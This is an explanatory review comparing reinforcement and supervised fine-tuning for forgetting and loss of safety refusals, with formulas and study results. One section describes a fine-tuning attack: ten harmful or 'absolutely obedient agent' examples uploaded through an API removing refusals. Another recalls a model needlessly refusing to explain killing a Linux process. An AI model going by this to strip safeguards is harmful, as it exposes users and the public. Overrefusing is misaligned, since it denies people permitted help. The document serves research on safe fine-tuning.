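# Does reinforcement fine-tuning on a narrow task preserve a model's abilities and refusals better than supervised fine-tuning?

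## The two kinds of fine-tuning and what they may damage

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning trains this finished model further on a smaller set of material chosen for one purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce supplied example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes its own answers, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and changes made for one task can make the model worse at others. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that RFT causes less of this damage than SFT.

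Many customers fine-tune a model without ever getting a copy of it, because the makers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes this arrangement, in which the customer uploads data, the provider updates the model, and the customer uses the result.

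Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the usual reasons for fine-tuning a model instead of writing better instructions into the prompt. A tuned model avoids the extra cost of a long prompt at every call, and its results are often better and steadier. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is now winding down, lists diagnosis from a patient's history and the search for relevant passages in case law as suitable jobs. A customer can easily measure performance on the target task, the one the tuning is for, but the prior tasks, meaning everything else the original model could do, are easier to neglect.

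### Two losses

Training works by making a number smaller, the loss. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the loss of SFT beside the loss of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family of methods that RFT uses:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim s(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log m(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log m(y\mid x)\big]$$

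Here *x* is a prompt from the training set, and *y* is an answer to it. The model in training is *m*, and *m*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it answers *x* with *y*. E is an average over the training prompts and over answers from the source named beneath it. The letter *s* stands for the source of the example answers, such as a team of human writers or a stronger model. The advantage, *A*(*x*,*y*), is the reward of this answer measured against the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. It is positive when the answer is better than usual and negative when it is worse.

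The two formulas are nearly the same but differ in two places. The first is the subscript under the E, which specifies where the answers come from. In SFT they come from an outside source and stay the same throughout training, while in RFT the current model generates them, which researchers call on-policy data. The second is the factor *A*, the advantage. SFT only raises the probability of the answer it is trained on, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. In RFT, a negative advantage directly lowers the probability of a particular bad answer.

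If the model already gives an example answer a probability of 0.5, the SFT loss on that answer is 0.69, in natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest toward answers it was unlikely to write. On-policy training samples an answer of probability 0.01 only about once in a hundred tries, so it mostly trains on answers the model was already likely to write.

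Each of the two differences can also occur without the other. A trainer can sample answers from the model, discard the wrong ones and train on the right ones as SFT examples, which is on-policy training that doesn't train the model away from bad answers. Or a trainer can keep fixed outside examples and add fixed bad answers for the model to move away from. Researchers can use these hybrids to investigate what causes any advantage of RFT.

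Training can be more or less on-policy. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen and colleagues distinguish training on answers that the original model generated once, training on answers generated afresh at the start of each epoch (a pass through the data), and reinforcement learning, which generates them at every step. In practice, even reinforcement learning is not always fully on-policy. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that trainers commonly take one to four update steps on a batch before sampling a new one. From the second step on, the answers come from a slightly outdated model.

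### One step of GRPO

*RL's Razor* uses a reinforcement algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model as a variant of PPO that needs less computation. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an additional network to estimate how good an answer will probably be. GRPO drops that network and instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. It suits verifiable rewards, which are scores that come from checking an answer against a known result or from running code.

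When rewards are either 1 or 0, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model produces four answers.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
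|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 60 + 42, so 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.87.) Every token, or word fragment, in an answer gets the whole answer's advantage, so the update makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely. The two correct answers are written differently but get the same advantage, so this reward does not favor either way of writing. SFT on a single example would have taught the model the example's wording along with the result.

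If only one of the four answers had been correct, it would have received +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. OpenAI likewise tells customers that RFT cannot improve a model that never succeeds at a task. At a success rate of 1 percent, a group of four contains a correct answer only about 4 percent of the time.

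GRPO usually limits how much training changes the model in two ways. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion since the answer was sampled. A separate penalty grows with the model's distance from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. According to Lambert, many who train models to reason leave out the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also left it out of their comparison, which was a good choice because otherwise nobody could tell whether RFT or the penalty had preserved the model.

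### KL divergence

The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same answers it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because the order matters.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no, and the original model gives each half the time. After fine-tuning, the model answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1. With the original model first, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. With the fine-tuned model first, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. If the fine-tuned model never answers no, the first figure becomes infinite, while the second rises only to 0.69. Roughly, the divergence with the original model first is large when the fine-tuned model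 has dropped something the original used to do, and the divergence with the fine-tuned model first is large when that model has taken up something the original hardly ever did.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the KL divergence with the original model first to predict forgetting, and they call it "forward" KL. The penalty in GRPO puts the fine-tuned model first. The names can be confusing because Lambert also uses "forward" and "reverse" for a different pair of distributions, the model and its training target. It is safer to check which distribution comes first and which prompts the researchers used to measure the divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the target task, and a small divergence on chemistry questions does not by itself determine how the model responds to a request for malware.

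### Four things that "preservation" can mean

Preserving a model most commonly means preserving its general abilities. Researchers use "forgetting" for the drop in performance on prior tasks that fine-tuning causes, and they estimate it with benchmarks unrelated to the target task. Shenfeld and colleagues used six for their language models, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). These benchmarks are proxies for an open-ended set of abilities, and none of the six tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

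Refusal of harmful requests therefore needs its own test. Qi and colleagues built one with 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 prohibited categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5. Other studies report the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The two rates may not add up to 100 percent, because a model can also give an evasive or useless reply.

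A third quality is the absence of needless refusals. Lambert recalls a query that became a common test in 2023, in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The model refused because it was unethical to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert warns against blaming such cases on the training method alone, since system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and the developer's choice of data also played a part. A test made up only of harmful requests would not detect needless refusals, and it would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

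The last ability that fine-tuning may damage is admitting that a question has no answer, because a fact is missing or the premise is false. Whether reinforcement fine-tuning preserves this ability depends heavily on the grader. Suppose a question cannot be settled from the material, but the reference answer is one of four options, and the grader gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The model guesses in three of four sampled answers, matching the reference once, and admits in the fourth that it cannot tell. The GRPO formula gives the lucky guess +1.73 and each of the other three answers −0.58, so the honest answer scores the same as a wrong guess. These scores are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and a customer can write the grader differently. In a worked example about a company's security policy, OpenAI's guide treats "needs review" as the correct answer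 wherever the policy document doesn't cover the question. The guide also warns against tasks on which a lucky guess can earn a higher reward.

A model can keep one of these qualities and lose another. For example, it can lose its refusals and stay as capable as before. Because answering a harmful request in detail requires capability, a low harmfulness rate can result from damage to the model's abilities. When Qi and colleagues trained for more epochs on harmless data, the harmfulness rate did not necessarily rise further. They suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

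### Safety loss under supervised fine-tuning

Models learn to refuse through earlier fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that more fine-tuning can remove refusals. But in 2023 it was surprising how little fine-tuning this took. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They used only SFT, with the first of the two formulas above as the loss and the system prompt and user's message as *x*.

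The most direct attack was to train a model for five epochs on ten harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent and cost less than 20 US cents. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3 to 50.0 percent after five update steps, and to about 80 percent with 50 or 100 examples. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorized ten bad answers. Screening the data for harmful content would not have been enough to prevent such attacks, because ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent", raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0 to 87.3 percent after ten epochs.

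Fine-tuning on harmless data matters more for an ordinary customer. The researchers trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
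| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting values for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ from the 1.8 percent above because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. The damage was much smaller than in the attacks. On Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse. Mixing in examples of refusal only partly helped. With 500 of them added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still ended at 19.7 percent, more than three times its starting rate.

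The same attack may well fail today, because these models are now old and the researchers told OpenAI of their results before publication. But the study led people to expect a loss of safety from SFT. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, the same researchers concluded that "most fine-tuning tends to remove the underlying safety guardrails". That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which included no reinforcement fine-tuning.

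Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and did not decide between them. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other things. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that a dataset in which every answer complies with the user's request teaches the model to comply. If forgetting is the cause, a method that causes less forgetting should also preserve more refusals. If the conflict is the cause, much depends on the grader, and RFT with one that rewards only compliance could do the same harm as Alpaca did.

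## Matched training runs that compare forgetting

To test whether RFT forgets less than SFT, and might therefore protect refusals better, researchers tune copies of one model on the same task, some with SFT and others with RFT, and then test them all on other abilities. Four groups published such experiments in 2025, and RFT preserved those abilities better in all four. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a fifth group (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated some of those runs with gentler SFT settings, and most of the gap in the repeated runs disappeared.

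### Comparing the best trade-offs

Shenfeld and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with three billion weights. The target tasks were math problems, chemistry questions, and tool use, in which the model chooses a software tool and fills in its inputs. SFT and RFT used the same prompts, and the reward in RFT was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They also tuned OpenVLA, a 7B model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. For OpenVLA, the prior tasks were opening and closing drawers.

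Every training run depends on hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, and the batch size, which sets how many examples go into each update. A higher learning rate usually makes a model learn more and forget more, up to a point, so comparing one SFT run with one RFT run can easily mislead. For example, an SFT run might reach 70 percent on the target task and lose 10 points elsewhere, while an RFT run reaches 60 percent and loses 2. RFT may be the better method, or it may have forgotten less only because it learned less. An SFT run with milder settings that also reached 60 percent might have lost only 2 points too.

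Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models under different hyperparameters and plotted each one by its target score and its average score on prior tasks. For each method, they kept the runs that no other run beat on both scores. The line through these runs is the Pareto frontier, which shows the least forgetting the method achieved at each level of target performance. Comparing two frontiers at the same target score shows how much each method forgets in reaching it. The comparison is also less likely to favor one method because of a lucky choice of settings. But a frontier includes only settings that the researchers tried, and it doesn't show how many of the other runs went badly.

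As the target score rose, prior scores hardly changed with RFT but fell with SFT. The difference was largest in math, where even a small gain on the target task with SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their prior abilities while their target scores were still fairly low, but lost them quickly as those scores approached their highest values. Customers willing to give up the last part of the improvement on these two tasks could therefore avoid much of the forgetting.

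### Gains and drops on three tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The target tasks were instruction following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an equation that yields a target number. Each run lasted two epochs on a training set of 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. For SFT, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B generated the example answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. GRPO sampled five answers to each prompt. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they used GRPO's penalty on distance from the original model, although most of their runs without it gave similar results.

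In the next table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the target task, in percentage points. The drop is the average fall on the tasks the model did not train on, which included competition math and two safety tests. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
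| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The smaller models behaved similarly. Llama 3.2 1B lost between 24 and 29 points under SFT and at most 1.6 under GRPO. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost between 6 and 30 points under SFT and at most 0.9 under GRPO.

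Instruction following is the least favorable case for RFT, because SFT gained about seven points more on both of the larger models. SFT also lost more than RFT did, by 24 points on Llama but only 5.4 on Qwen. If gains and losses count equally, RFT is better for Llama and SFT is better for Qwen, where SFT's net gain was 18.6 points and RFT's was 16.8.

The Countdown comparison is less fair than it looks because the published SFT examples contain no reasoning steps, as Joshi and colleagues noted when they left this task out of their own reruns. The SFT model had to learn to write the finished equation directly, while the GRPO model could reason before answering. This probably explains much of the difference in gain, and perhaps some of the difference in forgetting.

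Chen and colleagues also tested the larger models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to everyday requests over GPT-4's. Llama's win rate was 41.6 percent before tuning. It fell to 23.5 percent after SFT on IFEval, 11.6 percent after SFT on MMLU and 0.0 percent after SFT on Countdown, but stayed between 41 and 43 percent after GRPO. Qwen's win rate also fell to almost zero after SFT on Countdown. Training on this number puzzle probably made the model answer every request in the style of the puzzle, rather than erasing everything it knew about ordinary conversation, but the model is useless to a user either way.

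### A series of image tasks

A customer may tune the same model repeatedly as new needs come up. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this case with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text. They trained it on seven datasets one after another, including science questions, text in photographs, geometry and medical images. They measured forgetting as the difference between a task's final accuracy and its best earlier accuracy, averaged over the tasks.

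By this measure, SFT lost 10.4 points and GRPO lost 2.3. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 95.2 to 76.1 percent under SFT and from 95.6 to 93.0 percent under GRPO. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and ReMax, lost 2.1 and 3.8 points on average, respectively.

This measure favors a method that learns little, since a model cannot forget what it never learned. On the medical images, the original model scored 21.8 percent. SFT ended at 62.2 percent and GRPO at only 41.3, less than half the gain. Average final accuracy over all seven tasks avoids this problem, and GRPO still led SFT by 60.0 to 54.0 percent. SFT on all seven datasets at once, which is possible only if all the data is available from the start, reached 62.9 percent.

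The researchers then tested general abilities on MMMU (college-level questions with images), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and POPE (whether the model claims to see objects that are not in the picture). These are the scores when the model reasons before it answers:

| Test | Original model | SFT, one task after another | SFT, all tasks at once | GRPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
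| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 | 35.4 |
| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

SFT on all tasks at once lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14.3 points, so most of that damage did not come from training on them in sequence. But ReMax, another form of RFT, also lowered the score by 12.1 points. When the researchers asked for the answer alone, the ReMax model scored 41.0, one point above the original model. It apparently still had the knowledge, but its written reasoning had gotten worse.

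The lack of reasoning may also explain part of SFT's poor results. The model's geometry score fell from 37.7 percent to 20.2 percent after SFT. GRPO preserved this ability when the model reasoned before answering, but the score fell to 23.8 percent when GRPO trained the model to answer directly.

Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison on shorter series with a 3B and an 8B model. GRPO lost less than half a point on each, while SFT lost 4.4 and 7.1. A text-only 7B model gave a similar result on school math and medical exam questions. They also tried replay, the standard remedy for forgetting, which mixes old training data into the new. With 25 percent old data, SFT's forgetting on the 3B model fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, still well above GRPO's 0.4.

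### Whether math training carries over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first surveyed more than 20 existing open models tuned for reasoning. Gains in math mostly transferred to other tasks in the models tuned with reinforcement learning, while many of those tuned with SFT got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The survey cannot establish that the training method caused this difference, because the models also differ in many other ways, such as their data and starting points.

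The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base only on math problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. GRPO used the same problems and rewarded correct final answers.

| Average score on four tests | Original model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
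| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The SFT column shows the stronger of two versions, the one in which the larger model generated long reasoning before answering. The GRPO figure for other reasoning is the average of its four published scores, because the 60.0 printed in the paper does not match them.

In this experiment SFT improved reasoning outside math by 15 points but hurt conversation, instruction following and similar tasks. One of the researchers' examples suggests that the SFT model, having learned to deliberate over math problems, also deliberated over emails. They asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, and counted the tokens in each answer whose rank among the model's likely choices had changed from the original model. There were 14 in the GRPO model's answer and 158 in the SFT model's, many of them words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively".

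The experiment is weaker evidence about preserving a finished assistant, because it started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. The base model scored 10.0 percent on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, and GRPO raised this to 28.2 percent. Some of that improvement may just come from the model learning to give its answers in a usable form.

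### The learning-rate objection

The SFT runs behind all these results may have used settings that were too aggressive. Chen and colleagues tested one version of this objection by comparing learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same target score, even after ten epochs instead of two. They concluded that SFT faces a real trade-off between improving on the target task and limiting forgetting.

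Their test was narrower than this conclusion because it trained on the original model's own correct answers, a variant they call Self-SFT, rather than on the 70B model's answers used in the main comparison. Also, 10⁻⁴ was the default only for the 1B and 1.5B models. Their appendix gives 5×10⁻⁶ for the 7B and 8B models, but Joshi and colleagues found a value ten times higher, 5×10⁻⁵, for the 8B model in the training script that Chen and colleagues had released.

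Joshi and colleagues reran SFT on Llama with the learning rates from the script, and again with lower rates and smaller batches. They also reran GRPO. Each cell below shows the change on the target task, then the average change on prior tasks.

| Model and target task | SFT, rate from the script | SFT, gentler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
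| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The most striking 2025 result, a 38.5-point loss after SFT of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, therefore seems to come from a bad choice of settings, since the gentler run learned more than the aggressive one and forgot nothing. The original run also probably did not use the learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ given in the appendix, because a rate twice as high, 10⁻⁵, did no harm.

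The gentler MMLU run on the 8B model used a fifth of the learning rate and a batch size of 16 instead of 128, so it made eight times as many updates in the same two epochs. These smaller updates taught the model the task without the damage that fewer, larger ones had caused. Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate and added epochs but do not report trying smaller batches, which may be why their low-rate runs fell short.

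GRPO kept an advantage in some of the reruns. On the 1B model tuned on MMLU, it gained more and lost less than SFT. On the 1B model tuned on IFEval, there was again a trade-off, with SFT gaining three points more and losing 3.6 points more. These differences are a few points, compared with 20 to 30 in the earlier comparison. The reruns may also favor SFT, because the researchers searched for better SFT settings but report only one GRPO setting for each case. GRPO's gain on the 8B model tuned on MMLU had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three repetitions, so the tie in the first row is approximate.

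### How far gentle tuning goes

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, but compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) instead of RFT. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer and learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself that can see the example answer. SDFT is on-policy like RFT but has no grader or reward. The search therefore tests whether SFT can match on-policy training, which is only indirect evidence about whether it can match RFT.

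Gentle settings made SFT competitive with SDFT on chemistry questions and tool use, but left it clearly behind on questions from the American bar exam. On chemistry questions from the same collection that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the best SFT setting gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, the two methods were about equal. On the bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With losses elsewhere limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gained 18.5.

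The chemistry result is hard to reconcile with the steep SFT frontier that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Their search may have missed the gentle settings that worked so well here. Or their 3B model may have been more fragile than a 7B one, which would fit the Llama reruns, where gentle SFT harmed the 1B model more than the 8B model. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the GRPO experiments from *RL's Razor*, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

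The objection doesn't refute Lai and colleagues' findings either. Their SFT runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 24, close to the gentle settings that protected Llama 3.1 8B from forgetting, and their model still forgot a great deal. But their RFT runs used a tenth of that learning rate, and they report no SFT run at the lower rate.

Other studies also found that a lower learning rate protects a model's existing abilities, but they disagree about how much it limits learning of the new task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) concludes that low rates in fine-tuning implicitly favor keeping the original model's features and capabilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured the tradeoff in models tuned on Galician, a language spoken in northwestern Spain. After ordinary SFT, Qwen3-4B won or tied 89.0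 percent of comparisons with its original version, where 50 percent would mean no progress, but its scores on four general tests fell by an average of 14.3 points. With a small learning rate, those scores fell by only 0.7 points, but the model won or tied 77.5 percent of comparisons, almost a third less improvement. A second model lost much less of its improvement, going from 97.0 to 94.0 percent, while its average drop on the general tests shrank from 8.5 to 1.8 points.

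*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) reports worse results on a task of labeling words by their part of speech. At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the model avoided severe forgetting but did not learn the task, and at a middle rate it learned poorly and still forgot a lot. That lowest rate was the highest that Joshi and colleagues tried on Qwen. The same rate can evidently be too high for one combination of model and task and too low for another, so these numbers don't support a general recommendation.

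### Choosing settings by the target score

Developers typically try several settings and keep the run with the best target score, which makes the problem worse. In the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the SFT run with the best target score gained 2.2 points more on the target task than the run with the best balance, but lost 7.1 points more on other tasks. On tool use, a run with a high learning rate scored one point higher than a run with a lower learning rate, but kept 9 points less of the prior abilities. On-policy training did not remove this danger, since SDFT showed a milder form of the same pattern on chemistry. But SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between slight and severe forgetting, so a developer who never tests the prior tasks has more room for error.

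Large losses are still common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and found that SFT lowered general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average. The study did not compare them with RFT models. It points out that one request often needs both the new ability and an old one. For example, when a user asks for a math solution written only in lowercase letters, a model that solves the problem but ignores the lowercase instruction has failed the request.

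The choice of test also affects how bad the forgetting looks. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues found losses of 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the scoring does not depend on the model writing a usable answer. The losses were 20 to 49 points on tests that require free writing, such as code and instruction following. In one of their SFT runs on tool use, the IFEval score fell from 73 to 40 percent, while the MMLU score fell by just over one point.

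Joshi and colleagues tested nine categories of prior abilities, but three of them (MMLU, math problems, and refusal of harmful requests) were enough to pick the same settings as all nine. They also describe a search that starts with the smallest batch and lowers the learning rate whenever the loss of prior abilities exceeds 2 points. It needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21 and found the best setting for two of the three tasks.

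### When reinforcement fine-tuning forgets

Far fewer studies have tested bad settings or long runs for RFT than for SFT. The clearest negative result for RFT comes from *Taming the Implicit* (2026), which trained image-and-text models on a long series of tasks with several methods. Over the whole series, RFT generally caused much less forgetting than SFT. The RFT methods GRPO and RLOO caused little forgetting through most of the early stages, which varied the subject matter, but markedly more in the later stages, which taught new kinds of ability. The increase was most visible after a stage on math and logic. ReMax, another RFT method, remained vulnerable to forgetting in this setting.

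The forgetting happened at particular stages rather than steadily, so a large change of task seems to have mattered more than the length of training. In a toy simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did.

Some of the 2025 experiments also found losses after RFT. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points on other tasks when Chen and colleagues trained it on instruction following with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. Lai and colleagues also ran GRPO without the penalty on distance from the original model. Training became unstable in the later tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. When the finished model reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2 on POPE, below both the original model's 86.6 and the 81.4 after SFT. The average accuracy on the seven training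 tasks, 59.5 percent, does not show this loss.

### Sizes and lengths of the runs

The controlled comparisons of SFT with RFT cover models from 1B to 14B. Only Huan and colleagues compared the two at 14B, using a single base model. Joshi and colleagues repeated their search on a 14B assistant model and again found that forgetting ranged from severe to almost none depending on the settings, but they tested SFT and SDFT, not RFT. Chen and colleagues leave larger models and datasets to future work.

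The runs were also short. SFT on 12,000 MMLU questions, with a batch size of 128 and two epochs, makes fewer than 200 updates. Joshi and colleagues' chemistry set has 2,674 training examples, and Huan and colleagues' math set has about 47,000. This scale is realistic for a customer with a few thousand examples, but it is poor evidence for what happens when a company keeps tuning the same model for months. The closest evidence for that case is the series of seven image tasks and the longer series in *Taming the Implicit*.

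## Experiments that isolate the cause

RFT usually differs from SFT in at least four ways. In RFT, the model trains on its own current answers, training pushes it away from wrong answers, an advantage estimate decides how much each answer counts, and a penalty often limits the distance from the original model. Any of these could explain why RFT causes less forgetting. Researchers have tested them by removing them from RFT one at a time, or adding them to SFT, and measuring forgetting. Most results suggest that training on the model's own current answers reduces forgetting, but some newer work suggests that this is not enough by itself.

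### On-policy data or negative examples

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two possible causes by tuning Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods. The methods used either on-policy or fixed answers, each with and without negative examples.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, during training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
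| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer an advantage of 0. If the model answers "What is 17 × 6?" with 102, 112, 96 and 102, training makes both correct answers more likely, and the two wrong answers don't affect the update. This is the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampling new ones as training goes on.

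SimPO trains on pairs of fixed answers to the same prompt, one correct and one wrong:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\log m(y_w\mid x) - \log m(y_l\mid x) - 1\big)\big]$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the correct answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the wrong one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. The researchers chose SimPO because simply raising the likelihood of good answers and lowering that of bad ones made training unstable.

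1–0 REINFORCE, which removes negative examples from RFT, had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which adds negative examples to SFT, resembled SFT. Negative examples were therefore neither necessary for RFT's benefit nor enough to produce it in SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached the same chemistry scores as SFT and SimPO with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model.

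This neat design covers only one task and one small model. SimPO also differs from SFT in more than its use of negative examples. Its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so training can lower it by making the wrong answer less likely without making the correct one more likely. The search for good SFT and SimPO settings included no learning rate below 10⁻⁵, and lower rates might have narrowed the difference.

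### The KL penalty and written reasoning

The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* caused little forgetting even without a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the original. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues tested the penalty by running GRPO with penalty weights of 0.05 and 0. The trade-off between learning the task and forgetting other abilities was similar for every model and task except the Llama models tuned on instruction following (IFEval). GRPO with the penalty had also caused the most forgetting in Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, so the penalty may matter more when a task already puts other abilities at risk.

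When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty from their series of image tasks, average accuracy on those tasks barely changed, so the penalty doesn't explain why RFT preserved performance on the earlier ones. Without it, though, training was unstable and the POPE score was lower, as described earlier, and the MMLU-Pro score with reasoning was also about three points lower. Someone planning a long series of tunings would therefore still have good reason to keep the penalty.

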